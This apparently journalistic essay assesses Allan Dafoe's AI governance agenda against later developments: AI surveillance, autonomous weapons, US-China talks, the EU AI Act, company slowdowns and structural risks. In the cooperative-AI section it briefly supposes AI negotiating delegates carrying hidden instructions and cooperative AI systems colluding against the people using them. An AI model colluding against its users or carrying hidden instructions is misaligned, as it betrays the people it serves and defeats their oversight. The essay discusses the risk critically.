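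Economic nationalism has grown, but only partly for the reasons Dafoe gave. Congress was worried about depending on factories in Taiwan, which China might attack, and about the chip shortage during the pandemic. President Trump's tariffs cover steel and cars as well as electronics. Fear that a foreign AI company will take all the profit plays some part in these policies, but fear of depending on a rival in a war or crisis seems to matter more. Fear of dependence can lead a country to subsidise its own industry even when the world market is competitive.

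### Watching the public

Surveillance was the risk that needed the least new technology. Dafoe said that sensors and software could already identify people by their faces or the way they walk, and Wiblin added that everybody was carrying a tracking device anyway. A government could combine such data to pick out likely opponents and then target each of them with persuasion, as advertisers were learning to do. In the agenda, Dafoe called the extreme form of this "robust totalitarianism". He also listed lie detection as a tool and warned that democracies could slide into such totalitarianism as power moved from the public to elites, and especially to leaders.

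AI mainly changes the cost of surveillance. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people to watch about 16 million, and relied on a large network of informers. Most of what they collected was useless unless somebody read it. Software can cheaply search millions of hours of video for one face, so a government no longer has to choose whom to watch.

Face recognition, which police were already using in 2017, is the best test of the claim about frozen technology. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched records of public contracts in China with news reports of unrest in the same places, and found that local governments bought more face recognition after protests in their area.

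It is harder to show that the purchases reduce unrest, since governments may buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, because people are more likely to protest on fine days and governments can't control when those occur. In places that had bought more of the technology, fine weather led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. The companies that won the contracts then produced more new software, for private customers as well as for the government, and were more likely to export. Government spending on repression therefore funded innovation, which in turn could make repression easier.

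This is good evidence that 2017-level AI can strengthen an authoritarian government. But it only shows that protests were smaller in places with more cameras, and China's government was secure before it had any. The technology also failed to prevent the protests of November 2022, when people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid lockdowns. Police later used phone records and cameras to trace some of the protesters, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Other governments use such tools in similar ways. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2025 that Iran was using drones and face recognition to catch women who broke its dress laws.

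Dafoe also thought that AI could help citizens organise and hold officials to account. Protest is partly a coordination problem, because few people will protest alone, but many would if they knew others were coming. An AI adviser could help people find out whether others are going, or search a government's spending records for signs of theft. But governments can monitor or switch off the networks this help depends on, so it is likely to be most useful in countries where courts and elections already limit what officials can do.

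### If soldiers no longer have to obey

Dafoe argued that autonomous weapons could make dictators less dependent on soldiers who might refuse orders. A ruler who wants to shoot protesters needs thousands of soldiers, who may have relatives in the crowd. When one unit refuses, others learn that refusal is possible and that the ruler may lose, so refusing becomes safer for them too. Dafoe said that many authoritarian governments had fallen this way. In Tunisia and Egypt in 2011, for example, the army would not save the president. Machines could instead take orders from a small command group, with no humans further down the chain who could refuse.

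Soldiers' refusal to obey was never a reliable check on rulers. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general in command of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The government removed him and sent his army in under other officers, and it played a leading part in an assault that killed hundreds of people or more. Rulers have also used foreign mercenaries, or soldiers from regions that dislike the protesters. Machines need people to maintain and program them, and these people can refuse too, but they are far fewer than the soldiers in an army and work a long way from the crowd.

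The case most often cited as the first autonomous attack does not fit Dafoe's scenario well. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that Libyan government forces had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which can attack without a link to an operator, against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel did not establish that the drones had picked their own targets, and the fighters were armed opponents in a civil war. Surveillance has helped governments against unarmed protesters for years, but robotic repression is still mostly a worry about the future. Dafoe's claim that 2017 technology would be enough for it looks too strong, because telling protesters from bystanders and police in a moving crowd is much harder than recognising a face.

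Software suppliers can also refuse some uses of their products, as Anthropic did in 2026. In February the US Defense Department insisted that the company allow any lawful use of its Claude models. Anthropic would not give up two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI could combine scattered records, many of which the government can legally buy, into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Dafoe makes a similar argument. Amodei objected to the weapons because current models were too unreliable, whereas Dafoe worries most about weapons that work perfectly.

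Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared Anthropic a risk to the department's supply chain, and the company sued. A government can get around a company's refusal more easily than a mutiny, because it can go to a competitor. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

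## What Dafoe wanted governed and what has been done

Governments have tried before to put a dangerous new technology under international control. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal advised the US government to hand the riskiest parts of atomic energy to a world authority, which would own the uranium mines and run the plants that could make material for bombs. Countries would do the safer work themselves. Inspectors would not have to judge a country's intentions, because having its own enrichment plant would break the rules whatever the plant was said to be for. That June, Bernard Baruch took a tougher version to the United Nations, in which no country could veto punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first, and the two sides never agreed.

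Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that the world had nearly achieved strong global governance of a powerful technology, nuclear weapons. He largely blamed Stalin for the failure, so he did not treat it as a clear test of whether binding control can work. That is partly fair, because one leader's refusal is little evidence of what willing governments could do. But the Americans meant to keep their bombs until the controls were in place, and a less suspicious leader might also have refused. Any plan for AI will also have to win over governments that distrust each other.

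Dafoe thought AI would be harder to control than nuclear technology. A country that gave up enriching uranium lost one way of making electricity, whereas giving up AI would leave it behind in every industry. The 1946 plan also relied on a list of activities that made little sense except as steps towards a bomb, and there is no such list for AI because its dangerous uses are so hard to separate from the harmless ones. The nearest thing to an enrichment plant is a huge data centre, which is hard to hide, but finding one doesn't prove dangerous use because ordinary businesses need them too.

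AI also gets cheaper much faster than uranium enrichment does. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe cited an estimate that the efficiency of training methods triples every year. A model that costs $100 million to train would then cost about $10 million two years later and $1 million two years after that. Running costs fall quickly too. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a paper that Dafoe co-wrote, put the fall at fourfold a year or more, so that a job costing $1 billion today would cost

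$1,000,000,000 ÷ 4⁶ ≈ $244,000

in six years. A rule about who may build a given model would therefore be harder to enforce every year. Dafoe's answer was that a two-year-old model is much weaker than the newest ones, which responsible developers could use for defence. He was less hopeful about biological weapons, because an attack can do great damage before a vaccine reaches people.

In the agenda, Dafoe described four kinds of international body, each stronger than the last. The first would only set safety standards, and he thought it feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. The second would also check compliance and authorise countries to punish those that broke the rules, much as the World Trade Organization does. The third would enforce the rules itself. The fourth would follow the 1946 plan: no great power would control it, and it would have a monopoly on developing the dangerous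 technology.

### Whether the US and China could agree

Dafoe listed six conditions that make an agreement on AI more likely: a strong shared interest, trust, agreement on the terms, easy verification, low risk if the other side cheats, and little incentive to cheat. In 2018 he thought the prospects for AI could be good on the first two but looked poor on the other four.

The shared interest has become easier to see. At a summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Axios reported that the US had announced a regular dialogue as well as a channel for AI incidents. After they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said both wanted some "joint guardrails", but did not say what these would be. Dafoe's condition also requires that neither side expects to gain much by acting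 alone, and the American government still talks about winning. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, the two leaders were asking for different things, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Trust between China and the West has worsened since 2018. Dafoe was optimistic then because he saw their relations as relatively cooperative compared with those in other arms races. China and the US have since fought a trade war, and the US has restricted China's access to advanced chips. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) described the leaders holding hands and briefly hugging, but the disputes over AI chips and export controls were still unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought that new American curbs on AI chips would test the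 improved relations. A friendship between two presidents may also not outlast their time in office.

The United States and China have hardly begun to agree on terms. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said after the talks in Shenzhen that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. In its own account, China said AI should stay "always under human control". That is a different promise, because an officer who approves a new target every few seconds is involved in the decision but has little control over it.

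Verification would be difficult too. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would struggle to confirm that a person really makes a decision, because that depends on software and habits that an army can change overnight. A limit on the largest training runs would be easier to check, because those runs need many chips in one place. Neither government has announced any inspections.

The last three conditions affect each other, as the earlier example of two rival states can show. Suppose that both have promised to be careful, which is worth 4 to each, and that cheating is worth 5 if it succeeds. If the other side notices in time, it speeds up too and the cheat gets only 2. When the probability of getting caught is d, cheating is worth

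5(1 − d) + 2d = 5 − 3d.

This is less than 4 when d is above 1/3, so fairly weak inspections would be enough. If a secret lead is instead worth 100, because the winner expects to dominate for good, cheating is worth 100 − 98d, and inspectors would have to catch about 98% of cheats. Governments that believe the first to build superintelligence wins everything would therefore need almost perfect inspections.

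The risk to the honest side also depends on how long a cheat would need to get ahead. Dafoe hoped that this "breakout time" would be long, and that there would be a period when people could predict that AI would not be transformative in the next few years. Neither looks likely now. The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, and both countries' models are improving quickly.

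Chatham House argues that cooperation on AI is nearly impossible at present and that lasting rules may come only after a crisis. The September agreement shows that small steps are possible before then. An incident channel needs little trust and no inspections, because neither side gives anything up by having a way to explain an accident. The US and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, when they agreed on little else. But a hotline does not limit what anyone builds, nor does anything the US and China have announced.

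### Rival views on who should make the rules

The strictest proposals are for binding international control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, wherever it was built. They think a national ban would only move the danger abroad, so they want a treaty to stop development everywhere and monitor AI chips.

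Supporters of national law reply that only a state can force a company to hand over evidence or withdraw a product, and that it can do so without waiting for China to agree. Companies that prefer voluntary commitments say they understand their own models best and that a law may be out of date before it takes effect.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to restricting who can have powerful AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They think that limiting powerful AI to a few trusted groups would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if those groups failed. They would rather make society resilient, for example by improving the email filters that catch fraudulent messages instead of trying to build a model that can't write them.

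Trump's objection is mainly about competition. In November 2026 he said he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the US far behind China. Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

Much of this disagreement is about how quickly AI could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right if harm builds up slowly, because people can adapt as they go. But resilience may come too late if a single model could cause an irreversible disaster. Dafoe has not taken a side, at least in print. Genewein and colleagues treat "normal technology" as a real possibility alongside much faster change.

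### Laws, promises and a slowdown

The European Union has the most developed law. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Bans on a few uses took effect in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed that August. The European Commission gained the power to fine those developers in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months.

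Britain and the US opened AI safety institutes in 2023, and other countries followed. The institutes test AI models and develop testing methods, but the British and American ones had no power to block a release when they opened. Both governments have since dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

The US still relies on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of all kinds. Reuters reported in December that six of the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

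Congress has three major proposals before it, and none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Their main differences are these:

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
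| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest and has one Republican backer, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Some companies have begun to slow themselves down. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones) until its filters against misuse improved. The delay itself will probably achieve little. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

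On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise a limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that this measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. One of Dafoe's worries was that governments would be unable to agree on what to measure, and these two American companies can't yet agree on it either, though both want limits.

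The companies may also be breaking the law by trying to agree on a slowdown. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down was an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks, whereas Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The complaint has some basis, because a deal to slow down could protect the public but also shield the leading companies from newcomers. In 2025 Dafoe said that cooperation can harm those it leaves out, and gave the rules on how companies may deal with each other as an example.

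### Risks that no test of a model can find

Most of these measures are meant to catch dangerous models, but few of Dafoe's 2018 risks come from such models. In 2019, he and Remco Zwetsloot drew attention to structural risks because people usually sorted a technology's dangers into only accidents and misuse. Dafoe's example of a structural risk, which he gave to 80,000 Hours, was the Cuban missile crisis. The weapons were not defective and the leaders were not criminals, but the rivalry between their countries led them to gamble with nuclear war.

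His other example was the railway. Some historians argue that railways gave an advantage to whichever army mobilised first, and that the timetables made mobilisation hard to stop once it had begun. Inspecting a train would not have revealed these effects. Similarly, an auditor can find out whether a model helps hackers, but not whether it will lower wages or make a nuclear rival nervous.

The measures that address Dafoe's risks have large gaps. The EU restricts police use of live face recognition in public places, but its AI Act does not apply to military or national security uses. The Shenzhen understanding on human control concerns weapons, but it is vague and unwritten. The accord's deadlines do not cover jobs, market power or surveillance. Governments could deal with some of these issues through existing tax, competition and privacy law, without special AI laws.

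### Inside DeepMind

Dafoe left Oxford for DeepMind in 2021. He had already been advising two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and thought he could do more from inside, where he would understand the decisions better and reach more of the people making them. He believed from history that a lot depends at critical moments on who is present and what ideas they bring. He also wanted to help leaders he considered careful and wise. The *Team* page of GovAI, the centre he founded, gives his current post as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance.

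In 2025 Wiblin put to Dafoe the objection that a company about to sell a model should not decide whether it is safe. Dafoe largely agreed. He said that governments, outside testers and non-profits all had a role. He described the companies' own safety rules as a first guess at what later regulation might look like, and did not want each company to keep its own rules permanently.

This leaves open what should happen while the company still decides. Wiblin also complained that AI companies kept asking for regulation without backing any law that would really restrict them. Dafoe answered that Google had worked hard to keep its promises to the White House and was helping to draft the code of practice for the EU's act. But those promises were voluntary, and the EU had already passed the act. His argument for working inside the company is hard to check, because good private advice leaves little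 public evidence. For example, Hassabis has published a plan for testing frontier models through the DeepMind Institute, but outsiders can't tell whether Dafoe had anything to do with it.

### Whether coordination would be enough

Dafoe wrote in 2018 that the right institutions were plausibly "close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the risks. In 2025 he said nearly the same about global coordination. If developers had only 90% solved the problem of making AI do what people intend, a coordinated world could use AI where it is safe and hold back elsewhere. Even if they had solved it completely, rival great powers would each have an obedient AI working against the others, and could still end up at war.

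The second half of the argument is stronger. The first half rests on the assumption that a coordinated world would be able to choose a good decision-maker and know where AI is safe, but governments can agree on a mistake. In his agenda Dafoe also worried that a powerful world body could become tyrannical, so he knew that coordination alone was not enough. Coordination may not be strictly necessary either, since the world got through the Cold War with very little of it, although Dafoe would say that the world took terrible risks in doing so.

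Dafoe proposed increasing coordination by building AI that is good at it. He helped found the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems can negotiate and keep agreements. Bargaining often fails because each side hides what it would accept. Dafoe imagined two bargainers putting their AI delegates in a sealed box that could release only an agreed deal or a report that they had reached none, so neither side could use what the other had revealed. But each would have to trust the box and the other's software, which could contain a hidden instruction. AI systems that cooperate well might also collude against the people using them, which Dafoe called probably one of the biggest drawbacks of the research.

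### A social science of the AI revolution

Dafoe said in 2018 that AI would affect so much of life that the world needed "a social science of the AI revolution". He thought economists were ahead because they could model growth and unemployment. Political scientists were interested but found it hard to run experiments on the future, so he urged them to choose important questions even when their usual methods did not fit.

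Economists seem to have gone furthest with the research Dafoe wanted. The payroll study of young workers and the study of face recognition in China are examples, and both measure what has already happened. Answers to harder questions, such as whether a government would keep its word about AI in a crisis, still depend mostly on argument. In 2025 Dafoe still called the shortage of social scientists "a huge gap". In June 2026 Genewein and colleagues also called for an interdisciplinary effort "of global scope", but Dafoe was one of 14 authors, so the wording may not be his.

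His career advice has held up better. He told listeners in 2018 that moving into AI governance was risky in some ways but safe in others, because so many employers wanted experts. His group had almost a dozen people then. In late November 2026 GovAI listed 60 staff, and a little under half of them do research, so its research staff has more than doubled. Bharat Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll study, is on its staff.

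Many of his former colleagues also moved into influential jobs. Jade Leung, who helped found and lead the centre, went to OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute and an adviser to the prime minister. Baobao Zhang, who worked with him on the survey of AI researchers, is a professor at Syracuse University, and Toby Shevlane runs a forecasting company. These examples leave out anyone who tried to enter the field and failed, but governments and companies did want people with this background. Several of the best known, including Dafoe, now work for the companies they used to study from outside.
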